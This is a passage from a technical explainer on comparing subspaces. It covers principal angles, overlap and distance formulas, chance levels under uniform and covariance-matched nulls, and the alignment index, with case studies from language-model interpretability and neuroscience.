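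Ye and Lim repair this by setting the l − k missing angles to 90°. The chordal distance becomes

(l − k + Σsin²θ_i)^½ = (l − Σcos²θ_i)^½

which other researchers already used under the name symmetric directional distance. The geodesic distance gains a term of (l − k)π²/4 under the root. Both are true metrics.

When the ranks are far apart, however, the added terms contribute much more to the distance than the angles do. For a one-dimensional gender subspace and a 27-dimensional profession subspace, the repaired chordal distance is 5.10 if the gender direction lies entirely inside the profession subspace and 5.20 if it is orthogonal to it. The largest angle is affected even more, because the repair sets it to 90° whenever the ranks differ. Code that computes ‖P_U − P_V‖_F/√2 without checking the ranks gives 3.61 for the contained direction, because it adds (l − k)/2 under the root instead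 of l − k.

Projection overlap has the opposite problem, because dividing by the smaller rank gives the contained gender direction a score of 1, the same as for two identical subspaces. Shai and colleagues state that a score of 1 means containment. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) defines the same score for subspaces whose ranks may differ and describes 1 as the value for identical subspaces, but a score of 1 implies that the subspaces are identical only when their ranks are equal.

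Dividing by the average of the two ranks instead would lower the gender direction's score to 0.07, even though the other subspace contains that direction. A low score calculated this way could mean either poor alignment or a large difference in rank.

Two coverage values avoid this ambiguity. Dividing Σcos²θ_i by k gives the share of the smaller subspace that the larger one covers, and dividing it by l gives the share of the larger that the smaller covers. For the contained gender direction these are 1 and 0.04, which shows that the larger subspace contains the gender direction and not the reverse. Dividing by the average of k and l gives the harmonic mean of the two values.

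### One name, several formulas

Papers define "projection distance" differently. Delogne and Jacques use it for the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles. Ye and Lim use it for the sine of the largest angle. They call the first quantity the chordal distance, as do Wang, Cottrell and Wei (2025) in *Multiscale Grassmann Manifolds for Single-Cell Data Analysis*.

"Overlap" is just as unreliable. Shai and colleagues use it for the mean squared cosine, while Feucht and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them when they measure how much the subspaces for the variables in their arithmetic tasks overlap. The two pairs of planes from the earlier example show how much the formula matters:

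| Source | Name in the source | Formula | 0° and 90° | 45° and 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | Subspace overlap | Mean of cos²θ_i | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feucht and colleagues | Average cosine | Mean of cos θ_i | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | Projection Kernel | Σcos²θ_i | 1 | 1 |
| Delogne and Jacques | Projection distance | (Σsin²θ_i)^½ | 1 | 1 |
| Ye and Lim | Projection distance | sin θ_k | 1 | 0.71 |

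Yamagiwa and colleagues also list a variant that takes the square root of the normalised score, which turns an overlap of 0.50 into 0.71.

The undivided sum grows with rank, so a value of 3.2 means an overlap of 0.80 for four-dimensional subspaces but only 0.05 for 64-dimensional ones. This doesn't affect comparisons when all the subspaces have the same rank. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) uses the undivided sum to find which earlier task most resembles a new one, and dividing every score by the same number would not change which task scores highest.

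Mean cosine and projection overlap cannot be converted exactly into each other. Because every cosine lies between 0 and 1, the mean cosine is at least as large as the overlap and at most its square root. For an overlap of 0.50, the mean cosine can range from 0.50 to about 0.71, and the two pairs of planes have the lowest and highest values in that range.

Choosing between the projection overlap and the mean cosine can change a conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces of a language model across domains such as medicine and code. Its "overlap-share", which is the projection overlap averaged over pairs of domains, is 0.513 for persona and 0.455 for topic. The corresponding mean cosine could be from 0.51 to 0.72 for persona and from 0.46 to 0.67 for topic, so switching formulas could reverse their order. The value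 expected by chance is also higher for the mean cosine.

### Choosing a summary

The right summary depends on the question:

| Question | What to report | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the subspaces share any direction? | Smallest angle, and how many angles are near zero | Smallest angle near 0° |
| Are they the same subspace? | Largest angle and both ranks | Largest angle near 0°, equal ranks |
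| Does one contain the other? | Largest angle and both coverage values | Largest angle near 0°, one coverage near 1 |
| How much do they share on average? | Projection overlap | No single threshold |
| Are they orthogonal? | Smallest angle | Smallest angle near 90° |

The smallest and largest angles show whether two subspaces share any direction and whether they match in all of them, but these angles are also the most fragile measures. Suppose two nine-dimensional subspaces match in eight directions, and the ninth direction in each is only noise. The largest angle could then be close to 90°, while the overlap would still be at least 8/9, or about 0.89. The smallest angle can overstate agreement because it measures only the best match, which can be close even when nothing else agrees. It is also zero whenever the ranks add up to more than d.

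For these reasons it is best to report the whole list of angles together with both ranks. Readers can compute every summary in this section from that list, but they cannot recover the list from a summary. The list also separates explanations that an average merges. Consider these two results for four-dimensional subspaces:

- 5°, 8°, 80° and 85°
- 40°, 42°, 48° and 50°

Both lists have an overlap of 0.50. The first suggests that the two layers almost share a plane and that each has two further directions the other lacks. In the second, the whole subspace has tilted, so no direction is the same at both layers. Using one projector to remove the concept at both layers would work well on the shared plane in the first case, but would leave part of every direction behind in the second.

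*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) interprets individual angles this way to compare gradients, which determine how training changes a model's weights. Many small angles indicate that two gradients mostly change the same directions, and large angles indicate that the dominant directions have rotated.

Printing every list of angles is impractical in a large comparison, since a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers. A heat map can show only one number for each pair. Projection overlap is a reasonable choice, as long as researchers name the formula, state the ranks and publish the angles with their code. A plot of cos²θ_i against i for a few pairs would show whether a middling score comes from a few shared directions or from angles that are all about equal.

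## What unrelated subspaces look like

The meaning of an overlap score depends on the subspaces' ranks. In 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of 0.05 is about thirteen times the average for unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces, but about average for unrelated 205-dimensional ones. To interpret a score, we need a null model, which defines "unrelated" precisely, and the chance level, which is the average score under that model.

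The simplest null model is a uniform distribution over all subspaces of a given rank k. Filling a d × k matrix with independent normal random numbers and orthonormalising its columns gives a basis for a subspace drawn from this distribution.

### Expected overlap

Let V be any fixed subspace of rank l, and let U be a uniformly random subspace of rank k.

1. The sum of squared cosines is tr(P_U P_V). Since V is fixed, its expected value is tr(E[P_U] P_V), where E[P_U] is the average projector over all draws of U.
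2. Rotating the whole space does not change how likely any draw is, so the average projector cannot favour any direction. It must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI.
3. Every projector of rank k has trace k, and cI has trace cd. Hence c = k/d.
4. Substituting gives (k/d) tr(P_V), and the trace of P_V is l.

Therefore

E‖UᵀV‖_F² = kl/d

Dividing by the smaller rank gives an expected projection overlap of max(k, l)/d. Only one of the two subspaces has to be random, so the result also holds when a real concept subspace is compared with random ones.

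The chance level depends on the larger of the two subspaces' ranks. In 4,096 dimensions, a one-dimensional gender subspace has an expected overlap of 0.0002 with a random line and 0.0066 with a random 27-dimensional subspace. Scores without a divisor have a much higher chance level. For GPT-2 small, whose attention heads use 64 of 768 dimensions, Yamagiwa and colleagues' undivided sum averages 5.3 for unrelated subspaces.

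Random overlaps also vary little. At low rank, the entries of UᵀV are close to independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, so the overlap of two subspaces of equal rank has a standard deviation of about √2/d, or 0.0003 in 4,096 dimensions. At rank 16, an overlap of 0.006 is then about six standard deviations above chance, so two subspaces can be almost orthogonal and still have an overlap with a tiny p-value.

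### How the angles spread out

The average overlap does not tell us how small the smallest angle should be. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections*, derived the distribution of all the angles as d grows while the ratios k/d and l/d stay fixed. For two subspaces of equal rank, with a = k/d at most one half, the squared cosines fill the range from 0 to

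4a(1 − a)

and the angles have the density

√(4a(1 − a) − cos²θ) / (πa sin θ)

The squared cosine of the smallest angle is therefore close to 4a(1 − a), which is about four times the average squared cosine when the rank is low. The table gives the resulting chance levels for d = 4,096, with exact averages in the row for rank 1.

| Rank of both subspaces | Projection overlap | Mean cosine | Smallest angle |
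|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 89° |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 85° |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 83° |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.13 | 72° |
| 199 | 0.049 | 0.19 | 65° |
| 500 | 0.122 | 0.30 | 49° |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Near 0° |

Mean cosine has a higher chance level than projection overlap, about fourteen times as high at rank 16. The smallest angle falls quickly with rank because it is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and larger subspaces contain more directions to match. Aubrun found that when each subspace has half the dimension of the full space, the angles spread evenly between 0° and 90°.

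Large subspaces can therefore look related when they are not. In their example, Fang and colleagues compared orthogonal complements, which removed the zero angles that the ranks had forced. But two unrelated 670-dimensional complements in 2,048 dimensions would still have an overlap of 0.33 and a smallest angle of about 20°.

When the ranks differ, even the largest angle can stay well below 90°. Aubrun's general formula puts the squared cosines between

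(√(β(1 − α)) − √(α(1 − β)))² and (√(β(1 − α)) + √(α(1 − β)))²

where α = k/d and β = l/d. For ranks 9 and 199 in 4,096 dimensions, all nine angles should lie between about 75° and 80°. A researcher who expected unrelated subspaces to meet at 90° would mistake this for weak sharing.

When two random subspaces have equal, low rank, we expect their largest angle to be near 90°. Absil, Edelman and Koev derived its exact distribution in 2006, and *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (Bar and Wells, 2021) restates it in terms of z = sin²θ_k. The density is z^{k(d−k)/2 − 1} multiplied by factors that only increase with z, so the probability of a largest angle below θ is at most about (sin θ)^{k(d−k)}. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the chance that every angle is below 89° is less than one in 20,000. At low rank, a largest angle clearly below 90° is therefore strong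 evidence against the uniform null.

The chance level has to be calculated for the same statistic as the measurement. Ackerman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces*, checked whether subspaces found in one group of people reappeared in a group made up mostly of their relatives. They compared each principal angle between two subspaces with a "random direction bound", a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace and random single vectors. Nine of eleven subspaces had most of their angles below the bound.

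But principal angles come from a search for the best matches, so some of them fall below such a bound by chance. For a rank-100 subspace in 4,096 dimensions, the fifth percentile of the angle to a single random vector is about 80°. Under Aubrun's distribution, about a third of the principal angles between two unrelated subspaces fall below that. Requiring a majority of the angles to pass, as Ackerman and colleagues did, is a sensible safeguard, because a single angle below the bound would be very weak evidence that the subspaces are related.

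### An 88.7° baseline in practice

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used a uniform null to study why language models choose wrong answers that their activations seem to contradict. They trained two linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The knowledge probe predicted the correct option, and the prediction probe predicted the option the model would choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and only differences between options affect its decision. They therefore subtracted the average weight vector from each one and took the span of the resulting vectors, which has at most three dimensions when there are four options.

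The baseline replaced the probe weights with normally distributed random numbers and averaged over 100 draws. Its mean principal angle was about 88.7°, which agrees with Aubrun's limit for rank 3 in 4,096 dimensions. On the three benchmarks with the largest gaps between knowledge and prediction, the angles for the real probes were roughly 60° to 80° in early and middle layers and close to 90° in late layers.

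The angles of 60° to 80° are far below the baseline, but this is weak evidence that the model links knowledge and prediction. Llama answered 56.7% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, one of the three benchmarks, so both probes had the same target on more than half of its questions. Training on overlapping labels can reduce the angle between two probes even if the model doesn't link what they measure. In the late layers, the angles match those of unrelated subspaces. Park and colleagues conclude that the model routes the two signals along distinct directions, though noise in the estimated probe weights would also push the angles towards 90°.

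The comparison between benchmarks depends less on the null. Across eight benchmarks, larger angles went with more disagreement between the knowledge probe and the model's answers. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama (p = 0.001) and 0.619 for Qwen (p = 0.106), so the evidence is strong only for Llama.

Park and colleagues also projected the activations onto each subspace and measured how similarly the two projections arranged the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 even where the angles were close to 90°, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. They explain that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can keep two projections correlated even when their subspaces barely overlap. This uneven variation also makes the uniform null a poor model of activations.

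### Why the uniform null is too easy to beat

The uniform null treats all 4,096 directions as equally likely. If most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions, an estimator based on variance will usually return subspaces within the span of those directions. Two such subspaces will overlap more than uniformly random ones, even if the concepts are unrelated.

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. If C is their covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, it is

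PR = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …) = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is m. If the variances are 2, 0.5 and 0, the ratio is 2.5²/4.25 ≈ 1.5, since one direction has most of the variance.

To find the new chance level, draw two vectors x and y independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The expected value of (xᵀy)² is tr(C²), and each vector has an expected squared length of tr C. The squared cosine between them is therefore about tr(C²)/(tr C)², or 1/PR. Adding this up over the kl pairs of vectors that span two random subspaces, and dividing by the smaller rank, gives an expected overlap of about

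max(k, l)/PR

which is k/PR for equal ranks. When all directions have equal variance, PR = d and the formula reduces to the uniform result. With a participation ratio of 200, the chance overlap at rank 16 would be about 0.08, twenty times the uniform value.

This approximation works only when the ranks are small compared with the participation ratio and no single direction dominates. Suppose half the variance lies along one direction and the other half spreads evenly over the remaining 4,095. The participation ratio is then 4, and the formula gives an impossible overlap of 4 at rank 16. The actual overlap is about 0.06, because both random subspaces contain almost the whole dominant direction and otherwise behave like uniform ones. For real activations, simulating the overlap is safer.

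Statisticians make a similar correction when they test correlations. Two unrelated variables measured on n independent samples behave like random vectors in about n dimensions. When the samples depend on each other, Bar and Wells replace n in the null distribution with a smaller effective sample size, because keeping n would produce many false discoveries.

### Three stricter baselines

Each sample in a covariance-matched null distribution is the overlap between two random subspaces. Each subspace is built by drawing k vectors from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real activations, then orthonormalising them. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution to compare with the measured overlap. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) uses this method. When comparing two layers, each random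 subspace should be drawn using its own layer's covariance.

If the prompts used to compute the covariance differ only in the day of the week, weekdays account for most of the variance, and random draws will largely recover the weekday subspace. The null then reproduces the effect it is supposed to test. Using varied text avoids this, as does subtracting each class average before computing the covariance.

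Label permutation shuffles the labels but keeps the activations and the estimation procedure. Each class average is then the average of a random set of examples, so it differs from the overall mean only through noise with the same covariance as the activations, scaled down by the class size. For estimators that use class averages, shuffling therefore works much like a covariance-matched null. Shuffling also preserves any bias in the estimator, which matters for trained probes because their weights need not follow the high-variance directions.

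When the activations at two layers come from the same sentences, the labels should be shuffled the same way for both layers. The residual stream carries each sentence's quirks from one layer to the next, so two subspaces fitted to the same shuffled labels can overlap even though the labels are meaningless. Shuffling the labels independently would leave out this overlap and set the chance level too low.

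Kumar and colleagues used shuffling to choose each concept's rank. This tests whether the concept's class averages differ by more than noise, but not whether two concepts' subspaces are related.

An overlap can beat a permutation null without being specific to one concept. Any two real concepts might overlap more than shuffled labels do, for instance because the model processes all the words involved in similar ways. Researchers can test for this with matched control concepts. Suppose a researcher claims that a model represents weekdays in the same subspace at layers 10 and 20. A suitable control is the overlap between weekdays at layer 10 and months at layer 20, with similar sentences, token positions, numbers of examples and ranks. If the two overlaps are about equal, the layers share a subspace for calendar words, or for words in that position, and the claim about weekdays fails. Similarly,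 the persona overlap of 0.513 across domains reported earlier looks less striking beside the 0.455 for topic.

The four baselines reject different hypotheses:

| Baseline | Hypothesis it can reject | What could still explain the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The subspaces are random directions in a space where all directions are alike | Both follow the high-variance directions |
| Covariance-matched | The overlap comes only from the unequal variance of the activations | Bias in the estimator, or correlated labels |
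| Label permutation | The same data and estimator would give this overlap with meaningless labels | Correlated labels, or structure that many concepts share |
| Matched control concepts | Any comparable concept would overlap as much | Differences that the matching missed |

Correcting for correlated labels requires changing the data. If the long words in a set of prompts are usually rare, the subspaces for length and rarity will overlap because the class averages come from nearly the same groups of examples. Choosing examples in which length and rarity vary independently rules out this explanation. No such set of examples exists for concepts that are linked by arithmetic or logic.

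### When most pairs of concepts beat chance

Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of arithmetic. They gave their three models two-digit addition and multiplication problems and recorded activations at the final "=" sign, just before the answer. They used five layers per model and only problems the model answered correctly. They defined 51 concepts for addition and 57 for multiplication, including digits, carries, partial products, parity and comparisons between the two numbers. They included a concept's value only if at least 30 problems had it.

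They computed the smallest principal angle between the subspaces of every pair of concepts in the same model and layer. They then drew 1,000 pairs of uniformly random subspaces with the same ranks and took the fifth percentile of their smallest angles. A pair of concepts counted as closer than chance if its angle was more than 10° below that percentile, with a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. The 10° margin excludes pairs that are only slightly closer than random ones.

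| Model | Addition: pairs closer than chance | Multiplication: pairs closer than chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 81.5% | 90.9% |

The margin makes the test stricter than a plain significance test, but two subspaces can still pass with very little overlap. At rank 9, the median in this study, the fifth percentile is about 84°, so the threshold is about 74°. Two subspaces would pass if one pair of principal vectors met at just under 74° and the other eight pairs were orthogonal, even though their projection overlap would be less than 0.01.

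The null also drew its random subspaces uniformly from all directions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the random subspaces they used as controls for their interventions, which match the rank of the real subspace but hold only a very small share of the activations' variance. The random pairs in the overlap test came from the same kind of draw. The activations' variance was far from uniform across directions. In the addition data, the largest variance outside a concept's subspace averaged 6 to 8 times what equal-variance noise would produce, and in one case it was 27 times as large. A null matched to the activations' covariance would have set a higher threshold for overlap, and some of the pairs would probably have fallen below it.

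Much of the remaining overlap follows from arithmetic, since most of the concepts are functions of the same few digits. In multiplication, the list includes one quantity twice, as the units partial product and the units column sum, so their subspaces must coincide. Other concepts are combinations, such as the pair of units digits from the two numbers. Each digit's subspace lies inside the combined subspace, just as the last digit's subspace lies inside the product's, apart from directions lost to the rank cut-off. The reported rates include both these pairs and pairs that no identity connects.

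The main problem with inferring shared machinery from overlap is the high base rate, since about four in five pairs of addition concepts have subspaces closer than chance. If a researcher finds that the carry and the last digit of a sum pass this test, the result hardly distinguishes them from any other pair, so it does little to show that the model computes them with common machinery. The researcher would learn more from where the pair's overlap falls among all the addition pairs with similar ranks, excluding those that must overlap by definition. Kumar and colleagues conclude from their rates that being able to decode a concept is not evidence of structure specific to that concept.

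The researchers also ran a test that partly serves as a control-concept baseline. Inside each subspace, the values of a concept often form a curve, such as a helix whose radius changes with the value. For 46 of the concepts, the researchers had listed in advance the related concepts that might produce the same curve. They projected the related concepts' subspaces out of the activations and fitted the curve again. If the evidence for the curve, relative to a smooth trend, became stronger, they called the curve "owned" by the concept, and otherwise "inherited". Of 1,330 cases, 1,077 (81%) were inherited, including all 217 curves for the answer's digits and the carries.

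One exception was the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20. Removing the subspaces for the two digits took away 70% of the variance inside the sum's subspace, yet the evidence for the sum's curve nearly doubled. The model seems to have a code for this sum that the separate digits do not explain. But the method can make an owned curve look inherited by removing directions that belong to the concept itself. It can also mistake an inherited curve for an owned one if a related concept is missing from the list.

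The amount of overlap barely predicted whether a curve was classed as owned or inherited. Among the twelve central concepts, removing the related subspaces took away an average of 85% of the variance for owned curves and 89% for inherited ones. Ownership also did not predict whether the model used a curve. Replacing the activation's component along the curve's directions with its average appreciably changed the model's output for 41% of owned curves and 42% of inherited ones.

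## Weighting overlap by variance

Projection overlap counts every direction in a subspace equally, even if the activations barely vary along some of them. The alignment index weights directions by their variance. It divides the variance in one dataset that another dataset's subspace captures by the most that any subspace of the same dimension could capture. Neuroscientists use it to test whether the activity of a group of neurons lies in the same subspace at two different times, and researchers have since applied it to artificial networks.

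### The formula

Let the columns of U be the top k principal components of dataset A, which are the k orthogonal directions along which A varies most. Let C be the covariance matrix of dataset B, with eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The alignment index of B with A's subspace is

tr(UᵀCU) / (λ_1 + … + λ_k)

The numerator is the variance of B that falls inside A's subspace. The denominator is the variance that B's own top k components capture.

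To compare this with projection overlap, let v_j be the eigenvector of C that belongs to λ_j, and let c_j = ‖Uᵀv_j‖² be the share of its squared length inside A's subspace. Since C = Σλ_jv_jv_jᵀ, the two scores are

index = (λ_1c_1 + … + λ_dc_d) / (λ_1 + … + λ_k)

overlap = (c_1 + … + c_k) / k

The index multiplies each c_j by B's variance along its j-th direction, and it includes B's weaker directions beyond the k-th. If B has equal variance along k directions and none elsewhere, the weighted and unweighted scores are identical. Each c_j is at most 1 and they add up to k, so the numerator is largest when A's subspace is spanned by B's top k directions. The index therefore cannot exceed 1.

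Principal angles alone do not determine the index, because they contain no information about variance. The index can also change when A and B swap roles. Suppose A has variance 1 along the first coordinate axis, e1, and 99 along e2, while B has variance 99 along e1 and 1 along e3. With k = 2, A's subspace captures 99 of B's 100 units of variance, but B's subspace captures only 1 of A's 100. The table adds two variations on this example.

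| Variances of A | Variances of B | Projection overlap | Index of B with A's subspace | Index of A with B's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on e1, 99 on e2 | 99 on e1, 1 on e3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 on e1, 99 on e2 | 1 on e1, 99 on e3 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99 on e1, 1 on e2 | 99 on e1, 1 on e3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The principal angles are 0° and 90° in every row. In the second row the index is almost zero both ways, although the subspaces share e1 exactly. An index near zero therefore means that most of the variance lies outside the other subspace, but the two subspaces can still share a low-variance direction.

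### Preparing a reach and making it

The index comes from Elsayed and colleagues, who wanted to know how the same neurons can prepare a movement without triggering it. They trained two macaque monkeys to reach from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The target appeared, and a cue to move followed after a delay of up to a second. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, from the primary motor cortex and the premotor area next to it.

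They compared two 300-millisecond periods, one while the monkey waited and one that began just before its hand moved. At each moment they subtracted the average response across the eight targets, so the remaining variance reflected differences between reaches. They then computed ten principal components for each period.

Each set of components captured most of the variance in its own period and very little in the other, and the alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys. An index that low would be unremarkable under a uniform null, because a random ten-dimensional subspace of a 127-dimensional space captures only 8% of any dataset's variance on average. But neural activity fills far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so Elsayed and colleagues compared the index with 10,000 draws from a covariance-matched null and found that it was lower than this null in both monkeys (p < 0.001).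 Random subspaces overlap more under the covariance-matched null than under a uniform one, so a uniform null overstates the evidence for overlap and understates the evidence for orthogonality.

Most neurons were active both when the monkeys prepared to move and when they moved. A measure of each neuron's preference for one period peaked near zero, with no sign of separate groups for preparation and movement. But which neurons varied together changed between the two periods. The correlations between pairs of neurons during preparation explained only 11% of the variation in their correlations during movement in one monkey, and 9% in the other.

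Four published models of motor cortex failed to reproduce the low index, although their individual neurons looked realistic. In three of them, preparatory activity stays out of the directions that drive the muscles but lies partly or fully inside the larger subspace that the network uses during movement.

### Orthogonal but linked

Elsayed and colleagues then tested whether preparatory activity still predicted movement activity. They searched for two exactly orthogonal subspaces. The two preparatory dimensions they found held about 70% of the preparatory variance, and the four movement dimensions held a similar share of the movement variance. A linear map from the preparatory state to the later movement state explained 95% of the variance in one monkey and 97% in the other. It also worked well for targets left out of the fit.

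They call this pattern "orthogonal but linked", and distinguish it from two others:

| Pattern | Alignment index | Linear map from one state to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | High | Good if the arrangement is preserved |
| Independent | Near zero | Poor |
| Orthogonal but linked | Near zero | Good |

The index does not distinguish the last two patterns. A low index shows that the variance moved to other directions, but the values may have kept their arrangement, as numbers did across tasks in the language models Hu and colleagues studied. Before concluding that a model replaced one representation with another, a researcher should fit a map between the two using some of the concept's values and test it on the rest.

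Elsayed and colleagues warn that using a decoder from one period to interpret another is appropriate only if the subspaces overlap. Similarly, if a probe trained at layer 10 fails at layer 20, the concept may still be present at layer 20 in other directions.

An R² of 0.95 for the linear map is weaker evidence of a link than it seems. Many motor neurons respond roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the reach and a preferred direction. If all of them did so in both periods, the eight targets would form an ellipse in each subspace, and a linear map can turn any ellipse into any other. The fit would then be nearly perfect even if no activity passed from one subspace to the other. Elsayed and colleagues' control does not rule this out, because it shuffled the preparatory values, which destroys the ellipse. The timing of the activity is better evidence that it flows between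 the subspaces. Differences between reaches faded from the preparatory subspace as they grew in the movement subspace, just before the hand moved.

In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2023) proposed how a network could produce this pattern. They analysed recordings from two more monkeys on a similar task and again found an index far below that of random subspaces. The neurons' preferred directions in the two periods were only moderately correlated (r = 0.4), as were their tuning strengths (r = 0.3). A network model with the same tuning statistics also had a low index. In their account, these correlations are small enough to keep the subspaces nearly orthogonal, but large enough for activity to pass from one to the other with little outside input. When they gave every model neuron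 the same tuning strength, the overlap increased.

### The hippocampus and links between brain areas

In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) used the index to study how people track several moving things at once. They recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, from 21 epilepsy patients who played a chasing game with a joystick. They mapped how each neuron's firing depended on the positions of the player's avatar, the prey the player went on to catch, and the prey the player ignored. Some patients also had a predator to avoid or wore an eye tracker.

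With ten components each, the indices ranged from 0.12 for the avatar and the ignored prey to 0.24 for the avatar and the player's gaze. The researchers call these subspaces semi-orthogonal, because the overlap was above zero but below a covariance-matched null. They then looked for linear maps between orthogonal four-dimensional subspaces and tested them on held-out screen positions:

| Pair | Alignment index | R² of the map on held-out positions |
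|---|---|---|
| Avatar and chosen prey | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Avatar and ignored prey | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Avatar and predator | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Chosen prey and ignored prey | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The index is nearly the same for all four pairs, but the map between the two kinds of prey is about three times as accurate as the others, so the strength of a link evidently has to be measured separately from the index.

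Decoders also transferred despite the low overlap. A classifier trained to tell left from right using the avatar's position was 73% accurate for the chosen prey and 32% accurate for the ignored prey. The second figure is well below the 50% expected by guessing, so the representations of the avatar and the ignored prey seem to share an axis with left and right reversed. The index cannot detect such a reversal, since variance is the same in both directions along an axis.

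The low indices are less certain, because noise could produce them too. If the avatar and prey maps contained only independent noise, each set would span at most 35 of the 726 dimensions, and the two sets would barely overlap. The null subspaces come from the combined data, so they would mix both sets and overlap more, making pure noise look "more orthogonal than chance".

Chericoni and colleagues checked for noise by splitting the trials into random halves and correlating covariance matrices. In 48% of the splits, the two halves of the avatar data resembled each other more than the avatar data resembled the chosen-prey data. The avatar's representation therefore differed from itself about as much as it differed from the prey's, so it is hard to say how much of the separation is real. Behaviour could have the opposite effect on the index, making the representations look more alike, because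 players chase the prey and look at what they are chasing. The positions are therefore correlated, and the same spikes contribute to several maps.

Variance also matters when one brain area sends signals to another, since the receiving area may use only some of the sending area's activity. In *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, Wu and Pillow (2025) describe a method that finds a low-rank weight matrix W to predict one area's activity from another's. Directions in the sending area's activity that W maps to zero are "private" and have no predicted effect on the receiving area, however much activity varies along them.

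Wu and Pillow's input alignment index measures whether W reads from the sender's high-variance directions. It takes the variance that passes through the weights, tr(WᵀCW), where C is the sender's covariance, and rescales it so that 0 is the lowest value and 1 the highest that any rotation of the weights could give. Suppose the sender has two directions, with variances 9 and 1, and W reads only the weaker one. The alignment is as poor as it can be, so the index is 0. Dividing by the maximum without accounting for the minimum, as Elsayed and colleagues do, would give 1/9, or 0.11. Accounting for the minimum matters most when the subspaces are large or the variance is spread widely, because even the worst-aligned subspace then captures a noticeable share of the variance.

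The receiving area needs a different formula, because the signal arriving along a direction is part of the receiver's own variance there and cannot exceed it. Both indices measure statistical prediction, so a third area driving the other two could produce the same values.

### Artificial networks

Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, used the index to choose between explanations of how the brain prepares a movement. They trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other, to control a simulated arm, and compared two ways of preparing a reach. One applied a constant input until the network settled, and the other used feedback to correct errors that would affect the coming movement.

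After 500 milliseconds of preparation, both methods produced the correct reaches, but only the feedback method gave an index far below the covariance-matched null, as did recordings from two monkeys. With the constant input, the index was close to the null because early preparatory activity was almost a mirror image of the activity during movement and varied in the same subspace. The index therefore distinguished two mechanisms that could not be told apart from the finished movements. This result held for all three types of trained network, with ten networks of each type.

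Another paper on artificial networks, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025), uses "alignment" for a different quantity, the cosine of the smallest principal angle between two subspaces. Each subspace has enough principal components to explain, for example, 95% of the variance. Variance affects only which directions enter the comparison. In the first row of the earlier table, a 95% cut-off would keep only e2 for A and only e1 for B, so the score would be 0. A 99.5% cut-off would keep both directions of each, and the score would be 1.

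### When variance is the wrong weight

The alignment index suits questions about where activity varies. It suits questions about computation only if the directions with more variance also matter more to the network's computation, which is often not the case. In Kao and colleagues' main 200-neuron model, errors in the preparatory state spoiled the reach along only about eight dimensions, and equally large errors along many others had almost no effect.

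In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify its inputs by an easy feature, which was a linear function of the input, and by a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both in the same way. But in the layer before that, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

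Suppose two such networks shared the direction for the easy feature but held the hard feature in orthogonal directions. If we ignore the rest of the variance, the alignment index would be 50/55, or 0.91, even though the networks would use different directions for half of what they compute. If they shared only the direction for the hard feature, the index would be 0.09. The projection overlap would be 0.50 in both cases.

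The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), therefore distinguish the share of variance that a feature's value explains from the feature's contribution to the output once the network has computed it. Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features came from learning order, because features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Nonlinear features can also be represented in several ways that are not linearly related, which spreads their variance over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, so a language model could plausibly have them too.

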